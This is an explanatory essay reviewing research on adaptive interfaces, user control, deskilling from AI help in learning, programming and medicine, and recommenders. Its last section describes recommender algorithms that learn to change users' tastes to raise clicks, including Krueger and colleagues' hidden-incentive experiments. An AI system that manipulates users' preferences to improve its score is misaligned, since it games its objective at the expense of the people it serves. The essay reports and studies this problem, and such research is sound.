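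For writing, the equivalent would be help that doesn't push everybody towards the same ideas. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) compares writers who have no AI, one general assistant or two assistants with specialised roles, because different assistants may expose people to a wider range of possibilities, though they may also distract them. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) varies when a person contributes to a story that AI mostly writes. Timing could matter for ordinary assistance too. Writers may never list their own ideas if they see the model's first, but if they already have a list, they can use the model's suggestions to add to it.

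## Does user control prevent the harms?

Shneiderman and Maes ended their 1997 debate agreeing that people must be able to overrule an agent. People can then correct software that hides the wrong command or narrows a feed too far, but only if they notice the problem and fixing it seems worth the effort. Most people like having control, and it seems to help them with layouts, but it helps much less with changes they can't see.

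### Two versions of Word

Microsoft gave people little control over the self-shortening menus in Office 2000, which they could only switch off or reset. These menus changed without interrupting people, but the Office Assistant, an animated paper clip introduced in Office 97, interrupted them to offer help. Microsoft later turned the Assistant off by default.

*An Evaluation of a Multiple Interface Design Solution for Bloated Software* (McGrenere, Baecker and Booth, 2002) tested an alternative to the shortening menus. The researchers added a second, personal interface to Word 2000 that began with six functions. People added more by picking them from the ordinary menus, and could switch between this interface and the full one with one button. Twenty regular Word users worked with it on their own computers for four weeks, then went back to Word 2000 with its adaptive menus for two weeks.

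Thirteen of the 20 participants preferred the version they had customized, three preferred the adaptive menus, and four preferred Word with ordinary full menus. Participants also found the menus easier to navigate in the customized version, and felt less in control when they returned to Word 2000. Compared with their ratings of Word before the study, though, only the ten who disliked heavily featured software felt more in control with the customized version. Ratings from the ten who liked having many features did not change significantly.

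These results don't show that people preferred the personal interface because they controlled it. It was also much simpler, and a short menu is easier to navigate whoever shortened it. Shortness alone wasn't enough for most people, since the adaptive menus were short too and only nine of the 20 people ranked them above the full menus. But the personal interface started out far smaller than the adaptive one, so size may still have mattered. When Findlater and McGrenere later gave adaptive and adaptable menus the same four promoted places, most people still preferred the adaptable ones, so control probably explains part of the preference.

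All the participants used the versions in the same order, so some of their ratings may reflect novelty or annoyance at losing a tool they had just set up.

Seven of the 20 participants didn't know that Word's menus had been adapting to them until the researchers told them. Six of the seven disliked having many features, so they presumably had the most to gain from a shorter menu. An off switch is not much use to people who don't know that the menu adapts.

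### How much people customize

Six participants in the Word study grew frustrated with how long customizing took and gave up, even though people rated the mechanism as easy to use and researchers sent them a questionnaire every week.

*Triggers and Barriers to Customizing Software* (Mackay, 1991) is the classic work on how users customize software. *Mixed-Initiative Support for Customizing Graphical User Interfaces* (Bunt, 2007) summarises Mackay's figures and those of later researchers. In Mackay's studies of a university computing system, 78 per cent of users customized something, but only 11 per cent did so thoroughly. When Page and colleagues followed 101 users of the word processor WordPerfect for 28 days, 92 per cent customized something and 16 per cent created macros, which run a series of commands in one step.

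The figures show that most people change a few things, but hardly anyone reshapes the software around their work. People often cite this research for the slightly different claim that users don't customize. The high percentages include cosmetic changes such as new screen colours, which don't fix a badly arranged menu. Mackay's users commonly said they were too busy to customize or didn't know how.

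People also tend not to revise their choices. In the 2002 study, they rarely removed a function from the personal interface, even when they no longer needed it. *Say It or Grab It?* (Elahimanesh, Belo et al., 2026) cites a similar result from mixed reality, where a headset places virtual panels in the real room around the wearer. Participants chose where to place the panels and changed their minds during the trials in only 6 of 57 cases.

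Perhaps the first choice was usually good enough. An unused command in a short menu does little harm, so it may not be worth deleting. An old setting matters more when it filters content. If someone tells a news app in the month before an election to show less politics, they might still be missing political news two years later.

One reason people don't customize software is that they don't see the options. Banovic, Chevalier and colleagues (2012), in *Triggering Triggers and Burying Barriers to Customizing Software*, studied what drives people to customize. According to Elahimanesh and colleagues, people customize substantially more often when the software shows them the opportunity at the moment it is relevant. Designers can build in such prompts, but the software then has to determine when to show them.

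### When to interrupt

Horvitz's 1999 paper gave a rule for this decision. His calendar assistant, LookOut, compared what it could expect to gain and lose by stepping in. In terms of time, with p as the probability that the person wanted to schedule something, the rule is:

- expected gain from acting = p × time saved if right − (1 − p) × time lost if wrong

With the gain set to zero, the break-even formula is the same as the one for the toolbar's accuracy. LookOut applied the formula to each email separately, so it could avoid acting when the right action was uncertain. Asking the user first takes a moment but avoids the consequences of a wrong action.

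Suppose that a correct calendar entry saves 20 seconds, a wrong one takes 5 seconds to remove, and a question takes 2 seconds to answer. Asking is better than doing nothing once the chance that the entry is correct exceeds 10 per cent, and acting is better than asking once it exceeds 60 per cent. If the person is concentrating on something else, a question might effectively take 8 seconds and a wrong entry 20. The software should then do nothing until the chance reaches 40 per cent.

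The arithmetic is easy, but software can seldom detect how busy someone is. *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI* (Luo, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) tested a way around this by letting people set the timing themselves. Its 66 participants solved Rush Hour puzzles, sliding cars around a crowded grid to let a red car out. Each puzzle came with a $3 budget, which shrank by one cent every second and by five cents for every move the computer made. Whatever money was left counted towards a bonus.

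One group pressed a button whenever they wanted help. A second group decided before each puzzle how long they could sit idle before the AI stepped in and how many moves it would make. A third group had no help. The AI was an ordinary search algorithm that always found the shortest solution.

The button and timer groups performed about equally well, and neither got significantly further than the people without help. The timer group rated the help more useful than the button group did (5.0 against 4.1 out of 7). That difference is suggestive at best, because it became statistically significant only after Luo and colleagues adjusted for how much help people had used or how far they had got. With 22 people in each group, it could easily be chance.

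If the difference is real, it may be because deciding to ask for help takes effort. People with the button had to keep judging whether they were stuck, while people with the timer made one decision per puzzle. Two people in the button group said they wanted the computer to step in when they were struggling, not knowing that the other group had this. But a single rule for when to interrupt is unlikely to suit everybody. One person with the timer wanted a button. Among those who had no help, 10 of the 12 who planned their moves said they would rather ask for it, while five of the nine who worked by trial and error wanted it to come after failed attempts.

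### Suggesting changes for people to accept

McGrenere and colleagues had proposed that software could help people customize by suggesting functions to add. *Supporting Interface Customization using a Mixed-Initiative Approach* (Bunt, Conati and McGrenere, 2007) describes MICA, a system that did this for the same two-interface version of Word. When users started customizing, MICA marked its suggestions in yellow. Users could add the suggested functions one by one, press "Accept All" or ignore them all.

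MICA predicted how long the person would take to find and click each function, given their experience and how often they would need it. Adding a function to the personal interface makes it quicker to reach but gives the person more to search through when they want something else. MICA therefore suggested a function only if:

- time saved on that function > time added to all the other functions the person uses in the personal interface

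A command that someone uses every day would probably pass this test, and one they use twice a year probably wouldn't.

Twelve people did repetitive Word tasks in a laboratory, once with the suggestions and once without. The main results come from the eight who customized both times. Seven of them preferred having suggestions. With suggestions, the eight spent 66 seconds customizing instead of 95 and finished everything in 28 minutes instead of 30, though the난second difference narrowly missed significance.

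The suggestions had a large effect on what people chose. People who received suggestions accepted 96 per cent of them. Without suggestions, people added 78 per cent of the functions that MICA would have suggested, and MICA would not have suggested about a third of the functions they added.

But Bunt and colleagues had given MICA information in advance about which functions the tasks needed, so its advice was about as good as possible. Accepting nearly all of it was sensible, though people who had stopped checking would have done the same. Including some bad suggestions would have shown whether people were still exercising control or just approving the system's suggestions.

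There are some signs of the second. No participants opened the explanation of why MICA was making its suggestions, though they hadn't been told what it contained. One participant who pressed "Accept All" lost track of what she had added, and returned to the customizing screen seven times without changing anything. In another study, Bunt found that most people wanted access to the explanations, in some cases because they made the suggestions easier to predict.

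MICA also made suggestions only after people started customizing. This made it unobtrusive, but it could not help anyone who never started. Of the 12 participants, 11 customized without suggestions and nine with them, so there is no sign that the suggestions got people to customize Word who otherwise wouldn't have.

### Telling software what to do in words

Language models might reduce the effort of customizing, because people could describe what they want instead of finding the right setting. Elahimanesh and colleagues tested this with ConverseMR, which lets people rearrange virtual panels in a mixed reality headset by speaking. A language model turns a request such as "Anchor the control panel to my head" into goals and limits, and the person gets a follow-up question if the request is unclear. Another program then calculates where to put the panel and adjusts its position as the person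 moves. People can refine, replace or undo a request once they see the result.

Twenty-four people looked for virtual keys in boxes around a room while two other tasks interrupted them. They also had three panels to arrange, which they controlled by hand (dragging them or using a menu), by speech, and finally with both. The table shows medians, and ratings are on a scale from 1 to 7.

| | By hand | By speech | Both |
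|---|---|---|---|
| "Felt in control" | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| "Easy to adapt" | 6 | 5 | 7 |
| Time spent correcting (lower is better) | 3 | 4.5 | 2 |
| Changes made, not counting dragging | 7 | 18 | 11 |

People most liked having both speech and manual control, although practice may explain some of this preference because that condition always came last. Speech alone did not get the highest rating on any question. Almost everyone thought that working by hand was better for small changes and speech was better for complicated ones. Putting a panel in place by hand is much easier than describing exactly where it should go. It is easy to say what the panel should follow, and once people could choose this by speaking, 13 of the 24 never opened the menu.

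Speech seems to have made people more willing to change things. Eighteen changes over six trials is about one per panel per trial, a much higher rate than 6 revisions in 57 choices. But the comparison overstates the effect of speech, because participants had time to set up their panels before every trial and many of the changes were repairs. After a spoken request took effect, the person's next request replaced or refined it in 64 per cent of cases.

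Some of this was people discovering what they wanted by seeing it, which Elahimanesh and colleagues regard as a normal part of the process. Some was misunderstanding. One participant asked for a panel to follow them while they were moving, and it did so only while they were moving. They had expected it to start at once and keep following when they stood still.

With language, people could give software a rule, such as showing the phone panel only when a call comes in. In a preliminary study, where 19 people imagined talking to the interface, 21 per cent of their answers included such a rule. When people used ConverseMR, the figure was 3 or 4 per cent. They mostly named a panel and said where it should go. An instruction for a panel to follow someone's head is also a kind of standing rule, and a 90-minute session gives people little reason to plan ahead. Still, the result suggests that people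 won't necessarily give software rules just because they can.

Unlike a menu, a speech interface doesn't list what is possible, and several participants said they couldn't tell what ConverseMR would understand. The menu experiments found that people become less aware of options they rarely see, and a system that takes requests in words may show them no options. A single failure could also put people off. One participant said that after a failure they would do the job by hand.

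### Switching off recommendations

Most of the experiments on control concern layouts, but *SwitchTube* (Lukoff, Rao and colleagues, 2023) studied control over recommended videos. In its initial survey of 606 American YouTube users, 48 per cent were trying to take more control of how they spent time on YouTube or planned to within a month. About half of the goals that people described concerned which videos they watched, such as more educational ones, and 37 per cent were about spending less time.

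Phones' screen-time limits help only with the second kind of goal. YouTube has some controls for the first, such as a "Not Interested" button, but participants in an earlier study by some of the same researchers found the options wholly inadequate. That finding concerns users' opinions and doesn't establish how many people press the button or how much their recommendations change when they do.

Lukoff and colleagues tested this more directly with an Android app that played YouTube videos. One version opened with a page of recommendations, suggested related videos and played the next one automatically. Another opened with a search box and kept recommendations off unless the user turned on particular categories. The third let people switch between the two. Forty-six people who wanted to change their YouTube habits used each version for a week.

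Nearly all of them used the switch, a median of 8.5 times in the week. Some were just curious about the difference, but others used it in a way the researchers hadn't expected. They searched for a video in the focused mode, watched it, and then turned recommendations on to see related videos. This let them explore without first seeing a page of tempting videos.

People rated their sense of control at 5.4 out of 7 with the switchable version, 5.0 with the search version and 4.1 with the recommendations version. They also found the switchable version the most satisfying. Being able to leave the focused mode easily evidently didn't ruin it for people trying to resist distraction, although it could have.

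However, most of the improvement in control came from the search version, and the further gain from adding the switch was not quite statistically significant. The default settings may have mattered more than the ability to change them. When recommendations were on from the start, people watched a median of six videos from the home page in a week, compared with one when they had to turn recommendations on.

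To make the results more distracting, the researchers also added the word "viral" to every search in the recommendations version, and they had no access to YouTube's personalized recommendations. Better recommendations might have both pleased and tempted people more. People always used the switchable version last, and the researchers didn't measure whether they watched less on YouTube itself.

A switch like this also controls only whether recommendations appear, not what they are or what the system has learned about the person. The same is true of a legal right to switch off profiling. Someone who wants more chess and less celebrity gossip has to choose between a feed that gets the balance wrong and no feed.

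### Feeling in control

One participant in the SwitchTube study liked having the switch "even if you don't use it". An option can be worth having just in case, but it can also make people feel more in control when they don't control anything more than before.

In the toolbar experiment with random buttons, people felt more in control when the suggestions were more accurate, even though they could do nothing more with the toolbar. Accurate suggestions can apparently make people feel in control even when the system is making the choices.

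Something similar may have happened with learning. Participants in the 2002 Word study felt better able to learn everything Word offered when they had their small personal interface. In the later PowerPoint experiment, people who started with a small interface recognised fewer of the program's commands afterwards. Both results can be right, because the Word users could switch to the full interface with one click and explore it whenever they liked. But McGrenere and colleagues never tested what the Word users had learned.

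People can see whether a control over layout works. One user of ConverseMR complained that it "says it is doing [the action], but it did not do it", and could tell because the panel hadn't moved. Someone who asks a video service for fewer celebrity stories can't check this way, because if they see three the next day, they don't know whether they would otherwise have seen three or ten. They could feel better about the feed even if the setting did nothing.

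## What happens to people's own skills when they rely on a system?

Being able to overrule a system or switch it off is only useful to people who can do the job without it. The clearest way to find out whether they can is to test them without its help. In recent trials, people who had practised with ready-made answers from AI usually did worse on such tests than people who had practised without AI, while those who had received hints from AI did about as well. The evidence that experienced people lose skills they already had is much weaker.

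### Adaptive controls in a car

In *Benefits and costs of adaptive user interfaces*, Lavie and Meyer (2010) had people drive a simple simulator while doing tasks with an in-car information system. The system had four levels of adaptivity, from manual to fully adaptive. Over three sessions, the researchers timed the tasks and measured how much the car wandered in its lane.

In familiar, routine situations, the fully adaptive system helped everyone, especially older drivers. In unfamiliar situations, which the system had not adjusted to, people's mental workload rose substantially and they performed worse. The intermediate levels of adaptivity kept people involved and helped them become more proficient at both routine and non-routine tasks, but Lavie and Meyer warn that even these levels can cause problems in non-routine situations.

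A designer who looked only at average performance in ordinary driving would therefore choose full adaptivity, because unfamiliar situations are rare. But those are also the situations in which struggling with a screen is most dangerous for a driver.

The experiments don't establish why people struggled. They may have trusted the system when it was wrong, never learned to do the task by hand, or had too much to do at once.

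### Not checking, not learning and forgetting

Suppose a translator who has used AI for a year sends a client a contract with a serious mistake in it. Perhaps she could have spotted the mistake but didn't check. If she started using AI as a beginner, she may never have learned the grammar. If she was already experienced, she may have forgotten it. Any of these is worse than forgetting where a menu command is, because she could find the command again in seconds.

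Each explanation needs a different test. To find out whether people have stopped checking, researchers have to give them wrong help and compare them with people who had no help. To find out whether help prevents learning, researchers have to let some people practise with it and others without it, then test everyone without it. To show that people have lost a skill, researchers have to measure that skill before and after people use the system, and compare the change with that in a similar group who never used it.

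### Looking less carefully

The comparison with unaided people matters because someone who accepts a wrong answer might have got the question wrong anyway. In the earlier experiment with 122 difficult questions, people often adopted the AI's wrong answers, but this didn't significantly lower their accuracy. Apparently, many of them had no better answer.

Medical images are a cleaner case, because doctors can often find the abnormality without help. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) cites two experiments. Du-Crow and colleagues found that people reading mammograms detected significantly less when they expected computer support. Troya and colleagues found that doctors moved their eyes less during a colonoscopy when software marked polyps for them.

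The mammography result is more worrying because lower detection means that doctors missed things, whereas smaller eye movements might just mean that they were searching efficiently. Neither experiment shows that anyone lost a skill, since people who search less carefully when they expect help may search as well as ever when they know they have none.

### Learning with the answers to hand

In the largest trial on learning, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) studied nearly 1,000 students in about fifty mathematics classes at a Turkish high school in the autumn of 2023, and reported the results in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. The trial covered four 90-minute sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Students practised with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, with a version that gave hints but not answers, or without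 AI.

In a study reported in KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests*, students with an ordinary chatbot solved 48 per cent more practice problems than students without AI, but then scored 17 per cent worse on a test taken without it. Students with a tutoring version solved 127 per cent more practice problems and did about as well on the test as students who had practised alone. The paper, originally titled *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, suggests that students used the ordinary chatbot as a crutch.

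Practice scores were therefore a poor guide to learning. A company that judged its chatbot by how many problems students solved while using it would rate both versions a success, even though one left students worse off and the other made no difference. Knowledge at Wharton reports that students who used AI, even high achievers, were also too optimistic about their learning.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, found a similar effect among adults learning something for work. They recruited 52 programmers, most with at least four years' experience, who had never used Trio, a Python library for writing programs that do several things at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two programming tasks. Half had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write correct code for both. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI help.

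Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, reports average quiz scores of 50 per cent with AI and 67 per cent without. The gap was probably a little smaller, because the paper reports a difference of 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. Either way, it was large and statistically significant (p = .01).

The programmers who used the AI assistant learned less, and it did not significantly reduce the average time they took, partly because some of them spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to it. However, everyone with AI finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people without it ran out of time.

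The largest gap was in debugging, which means finding and explaining errors in code. People without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them on their own, which gave them practice at debugging. Programmers also need this skill to check AI-written code, so someone who never learns it may later approve bad code even after reading it carefully.

Participants in the experiment were tested straight after a short task, which they had been told to do as fast as possible. The pressure to work fast probably encouraged some of them to copy the assistant's code without studying it, but deadlines do the same at work. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less from coding agents, because an agent's users need to think through fewer questions.

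### Giving up sooner

People may also do worse alone because they stop trying. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) tested this in three experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. Two used fraction problems, and the third used reading comprehension questions. In the fraction experiments, a chatbot based on GPT-5 already had each problem and its solution, so a person could type "answer?" and copy the reply. After 11 or 12 problems, the chatbot disappeared without warning, and the person had to do three more alone.

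Participants could skip any problem. Their pay didn't depend on their answers, and the instructions said there was no penalty for a wrong one. Liu and colleagues therefore treat skipping as a sign that someone chose not to try. The table shows the results for the last three problems.

| | Solved, after using AI | Solved, no AI | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
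| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment overestimates the harm. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but people with the chatbot could reach three by copying its answers, so the analysis left out 43 of the 163 people without AI and only six of the 191 people with it. The second experiment instead screened people with a test before the practice, and found a gap of six percentage points rather than 17. The six-point gap is the better estimate for fractions. The second experiment did not find a statistically significant difference in skipping.

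Skipping can explain at most about half of the gap in each experiment. In the second, people who had used AI skipped three percentage points more problems and solved six points fewer, so they must also have answered more problems incorrectly, perhaps because they had practised less or weren't concentrating.

Liu and colleagues suggest that after watching a chatbot solve problems in seconds, people find their own work slow and tiring by comparison. They also suggest that people who never work alone don't find out what they are capable of. A simpler possibility is that people were annoyed at losing a useful tool without warning and had no financial reason to carry on. The comparison group in the second experiment also lost a sidebar, but theirs held only solutions they had already seen, so they had little reason to miss it.

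Some of the comparison group may also have secretly used AI. In Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies on one recruitment platform, 35 per cent of the people told not to use AI used it anyway, and about 25 per cent still did after stricter warnings. Shen and Tamkin then changed platforms and checked screen recordings. Liu and colleagues also recruited online and asked people not to use outside help. Cheating by the comparison group during practice would make the experiments understate the harm, while cheating on the final problems would make them overstate it.

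These results are evidence about effort and practice over 15 minutes. They don't show lost ability, because people don't forget how to add fractions that quickly. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately and acknowledge that the effect might fade within hours or build up over months of use.

### Have experienced doctors lost skills?

The most direct evidence of loss comes from Budzyń and colleagues' study of 19 doctors at four Polish clinics. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, examining the bowel with a camera and removing growths that could become cancerous. At the end of 2021, the clinics introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen. It switched on automatically on some days and off on others, so the researchers could see how the doctors did without it.

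In the three months before the software arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a common precancerous growth, in 28.4 per cent of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months after, the rate was 22.4 per cent in 648 colonoscopies done without the software. The fall of six percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

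The study had no comparison clinics without AI, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, and the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of colonoscopies, with and without the software, rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the new patients may have had fewer adenomas. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London similarly warned that other factors could have played a part.

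With the software switched on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, a lower rate than before the clinics had it. Budzyń and colleagues take this as a sign that earlier trials overstated the benefits of AI by comparing it with doctors whom AI had already made worse. But a change in patients or workload could also have lowered detection both with and without the software. Advanced adenomas matter more for cancer, and the number found per colonoscopy hardly changed.

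In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI, counting polyps of at least 5 millimetres.

| Colonoscopies with a polyp of at least 5 mm | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
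| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the software was removed. The less experienced doctors' rate stayed above its starting point, but this difference almost vanished when the researchers adjusted for which doctor did each colonoscopy. These doctors had gained more than a year of experience by then, which could have hidden a loss of skill. Some of them did only 14 to 25 colonoscopies in the last phase.

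For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after the AI phase were 0.93 times the odds before it (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The figure for adenomas in Poland was about 0.7. The Norwegian data are therefore evidence against a loss that large, but not against a smaller one. However, the software did not help the experienced doctors find more polyps, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some may have been averse to using it. Any who ignored it were unlikely to lose skills because of it.

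The two studies could both be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when they were tested, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any decline may be temporary. If so, "deskilling" is a misleading name for it. A doctor who looks less carefully while AI is part of the routine, and recovers once it is gone, has changed a habit but can still recognise a polyp. This matters because a reminder could fix a habit but not a lost skill.

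A third study, by Okumura and colleagues, covered three years. According to Pedersen and colleagues, detection without AI did not decline after the software was introduced, and doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved faster. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls this a reassuring signal, but doctors also improve with three years of ordinary practice. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of doctors losing skills through AI in only one study, the Polish one.

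### Help that leaves people better off

Help from a system can teach people as well as replace their effort. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) compared doctors who first trained using polyp-detecting software to doctors who trained conventionally. Those who trained with AI did better on quality measures in their later colonoscopies. The study was retrospective and included only six doctors, so one or two talented trainees could have produced the difference.

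The result is still plausible, because the software marks a spot in an image the trainee is already examining, and the trainee can see at once what they missed. The trainee still has to steer the camera and decide whether the spot is a polyp, whereas a student who gets the answer to a fraction problem from a chatbot only has to copy it.

More often, help seems to leave people's own abilities about the same. Shen and Tamkin cite work by Wu and colleagues in which AI improved people's writing, but the improvement didn't carry over to later tasks they did alone. They also cite a study by Wiles and colleagues of consultants doing data science, which compared AI to an "exoskeleton" because the consultants lost their extra technical ability when they stopped using it. Their own skills had not necessarily declined.

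### Hints, explanations and attempts

The Turkish trial is the strongest evidence for hints, because the researchers assigned each student's chatbot. The tutoring version largely prevented the harm, but it didn't help students learn more than they would have by practising alone.

Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern in their second experiment. Of the people with the chatbot, 61 per cent said they had mainly used it for answers, and they later solved 65 per cent of the final problems. The 27 per cent who mainly asked for hints or clarification solved 76 per cent, almost exactly the same as the group without AI. However, people chose how to use the chatbot, so the hints may not be what caused the difference.

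People who reported not using the chatbot solved 89 per cent of the final problems, compared with 77 per cent in the group that never had one, although both groups had practised without help. This suggests that the non-users were more able or more motivated, even though they had scored about the same as everyone else on the three easy questions at the start. The people who asked for hints may have been unusual in the same way, which could explain part of their results.

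Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of their programmers and found six ways of using the assistant.

| What people did with the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Kept asking it to fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
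| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

These groups are tiny and the programmers chose their own approach, so the exact scores mean little. Still, the programmers who learned least wrote code themselves, then repeatedly asked the assistant to work out what had gone wrong and fix it. They took longer than any other group and did worse than those who handed over the most work.

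Making people try a problem before they get help may therefore not be enough. The seven who asked only about concepts also ran into many errors, but they fixed them alone and scored about as well as the programmers without AI. None of these trials randomly assigned people to attempt a task before getting the same help as everyone else, so it remains a reasonable guess that trying first helps.

Another safeguard, regular practice without help, may not be enough to preserve people's skills. After the software arrived, the doctors in Budzyń and colleagues' study still did almost half of their colonoscopies without it. If their skills really did decline, alternating between aided and unaided work didn't prevent it.

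Leaving the choice to users is also unlikely to be enough. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, most people asked for answers even though they could have asked for hints, which made sense when they just wanted to finish. A tutoring mode that people can leave with one click may mostly help those who would have asked for hints anyway.

### Skills that may not be worth keeping

In 1997, Maes was not worried that someone who delegates car repair never learns about cars. Similarly, few people now need to do long division by hand. If a reliable tool is always available, doing worse without it may not matter, and people can spend the time they would have spent practising on something else.

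Shen and Tamkin accept part of this argument. They left code-writing questions out of their quiz, partly because remembering syntax will matter less as AI tools spread. They tested debugging, reading code and understanding concepts because people need these skills to supervise an AI. This distinction is sensible, but the skills people need may change. If AI systems become much better than programmers at finding errors in code, fewer people will need to debug it.

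Liu and colleagues point out that a calculator can handle fractions, but a child who doesn't understand them will struggle with algebra. An adult who already understands algebra has much less to lose by using the calculator.

When the skill itself isn't the goal, whether to rely on the tool depends on how often it is available. As with the toolbar's accuracy, the break-even point is the loss divided by the sum of the gain and the loss, where the gain is the benefit when the tool is available and the loss is the harm when it isn't.

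Suppose a doctor finds polyps in 30 per cent of patients. With a detection tool the rate rises to 38 per cent, but relying on the tool lowers the doctor's unaided rate to 24 per cent. Overall, the doctor finds polyps in more patients than before if the tool is on for more than about 43 per cent of examinations. If it is on for 90 per cent of them, the overall rate is nearly 37 per cent, and the gain seems worth the lost skill.

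This assumes that the patients a doctor examines without the tool are much like those examined with it. That is reasonable if the tool is off because of a power cut, but not if it fails on unusual cases. The drivers in Lavie and Meyer's study struggled in exactly the situations that the system had not adjusted to. If a tool handles the easy cases and leaves people the hard ones, they need more skill than before but get less practice.

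## How could a system that learns preferences also change them?

In the menu experiments, the software didn't affect which items people had to select, so an adaptive menu could score well only by predicting those items. When people choose for themselves and the system is scored on clicks, it can also score well by making people easier to predict or please, even if nobody intends this.

### A feed that changes its viewer

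Suppose a video service can show someone either a varied feed or a narrow feed about one topic. The varied feed gets a click half the time. The narrow feed gets a click 40 per cent of the time at first, but each showing makes the person fonder of the topic and raises the chance of a click by five percentage points.

| Round | Chance of a click on the narrow feed | Expected clicks so far, narrow | Expected clicks so far, varied |
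|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 1.35 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 2.50 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 0.65 | 3.15 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 0.85 | 6.25 | 5.0 |

A system that looks one round ahead compares 0.4 with 0.5 and picks the varied feed every time. A system that plans for six or more rounds picks the narrow feed, because the later gains outweigh the early losses. Its designers gave it only the goal of maximizing clicks, and changing the person's taste increases clicks over those rounds.

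Product testing can have the same effect even when neither feed's software plans ahead. Suppose the company gives each feed to a separate group of users and keeps the one that gets more clicks. The varied feed wins a four-round test by 2.0 clicks to 1.9, but the narrow feed wins a ten-round test by 25 per cent.

Retraining can also lead a system to change users' preferences. A system that considers only the next round will usually still show the narrow feed occasionally to check its estimates. After three of these trials, the chance of a click has risen to 55 per cent. Once the company retrains the system on recent clicks, the system rates the narrow feed as the better choice even for the next round, and each further showing increases that feed's advantage.

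All this assumes that people like a topic more as they see more of it. If they got bored instead, a system that planned ahead would have more reason to keep the feed varied. More clicks also don't necessarily mean that preferences have changed. Many of the YouTube users in the SwitchTube survey were trying to change what they watched, so they presumably clicked on some videos they would rather have avoided.

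### Incentives that nobody intended

A recommender can become more accurate by predicting its users better or by changing them so that they are easier to predict. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) describe this problem for learning algorithms in general. For news recommendation, they regard changing the users as a form of cheating.

Their definition also covers changes in who uses the service. If a recommender is right 90 per cent of the time for half its users and 60 per cent for the other half, its overall accuracy is 75 per cent. If the less predictable half leaves, accuracy rises to 90 per cent, although nobody's taste has changed. A company that sees its accuracy improve therefore can't tell from that figure whether it has learned more about people, changed them or driven some away.

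Krueger and colleagues call an incentive "hidden" when an algorithm behaves as if it weren't there. For example, the incentive to narrow the feed is hidden when the algorithm looks only one round ahead. To test whether such incentives stay hidden, they used a simple game in which an algorithm chooses each round whether to cooperate. Cooperating lowers the current round's score by half a point and raises the next round's by a full point. An algorithm trained only on the current round's score should never cooperate, and the ordinary versions almost never did.

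The researchers then trained many copies in parallel and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the algorithms often learned to cooperate. The selection process favored copies that were scoring well, which tended to be the ones that had cooperated earlier.

Even without this selection, training a system to consider only the present can fail. In three of five runs, one common learning method ended up cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time. An algorithm that cooperates now has usually cooperated in the previous round as well, so its current score includes the reward from that earlier cooperation, and cooperating seems to raise the score immediately.

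In a simulated news service, Krueger and colleagues found that selecting among recommenders improved accuracy faster but also made readers' interests shift faster and further. Above 60 per cent accuracy, recommenders that had gone through selection caused more change than equally accurate ones that had not. The researchers also tried moving the algorithms between copies of the environment so that none could benefit from the changes it had caused. This largely solved the problem in the game but did not work well in the news service.

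The researchers built the simulation so that readers became more interested in whatever they saw. It shows that selection can amplify this effect if real readers respond the same way, but it can't show that they do.

### Measuring the shift in a simulation

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) compared recommenders that planned ahead with ones that didn't. The simulated users gradually adopted tastes they expected the recommender to satisfy. Users with certain tastes chose more consistently, so a recommender could get more engagement by moving them towards those tastes.

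The table shows the engagement each recommender achieved. It also shows how the same recommendations score by the users' original tastes and by the tastes those users would have developed if the recommendations had been random.

| Recommender | Engagement | Judged by original tastes | Judged by tastes after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks one step ahead | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Plans ahead | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
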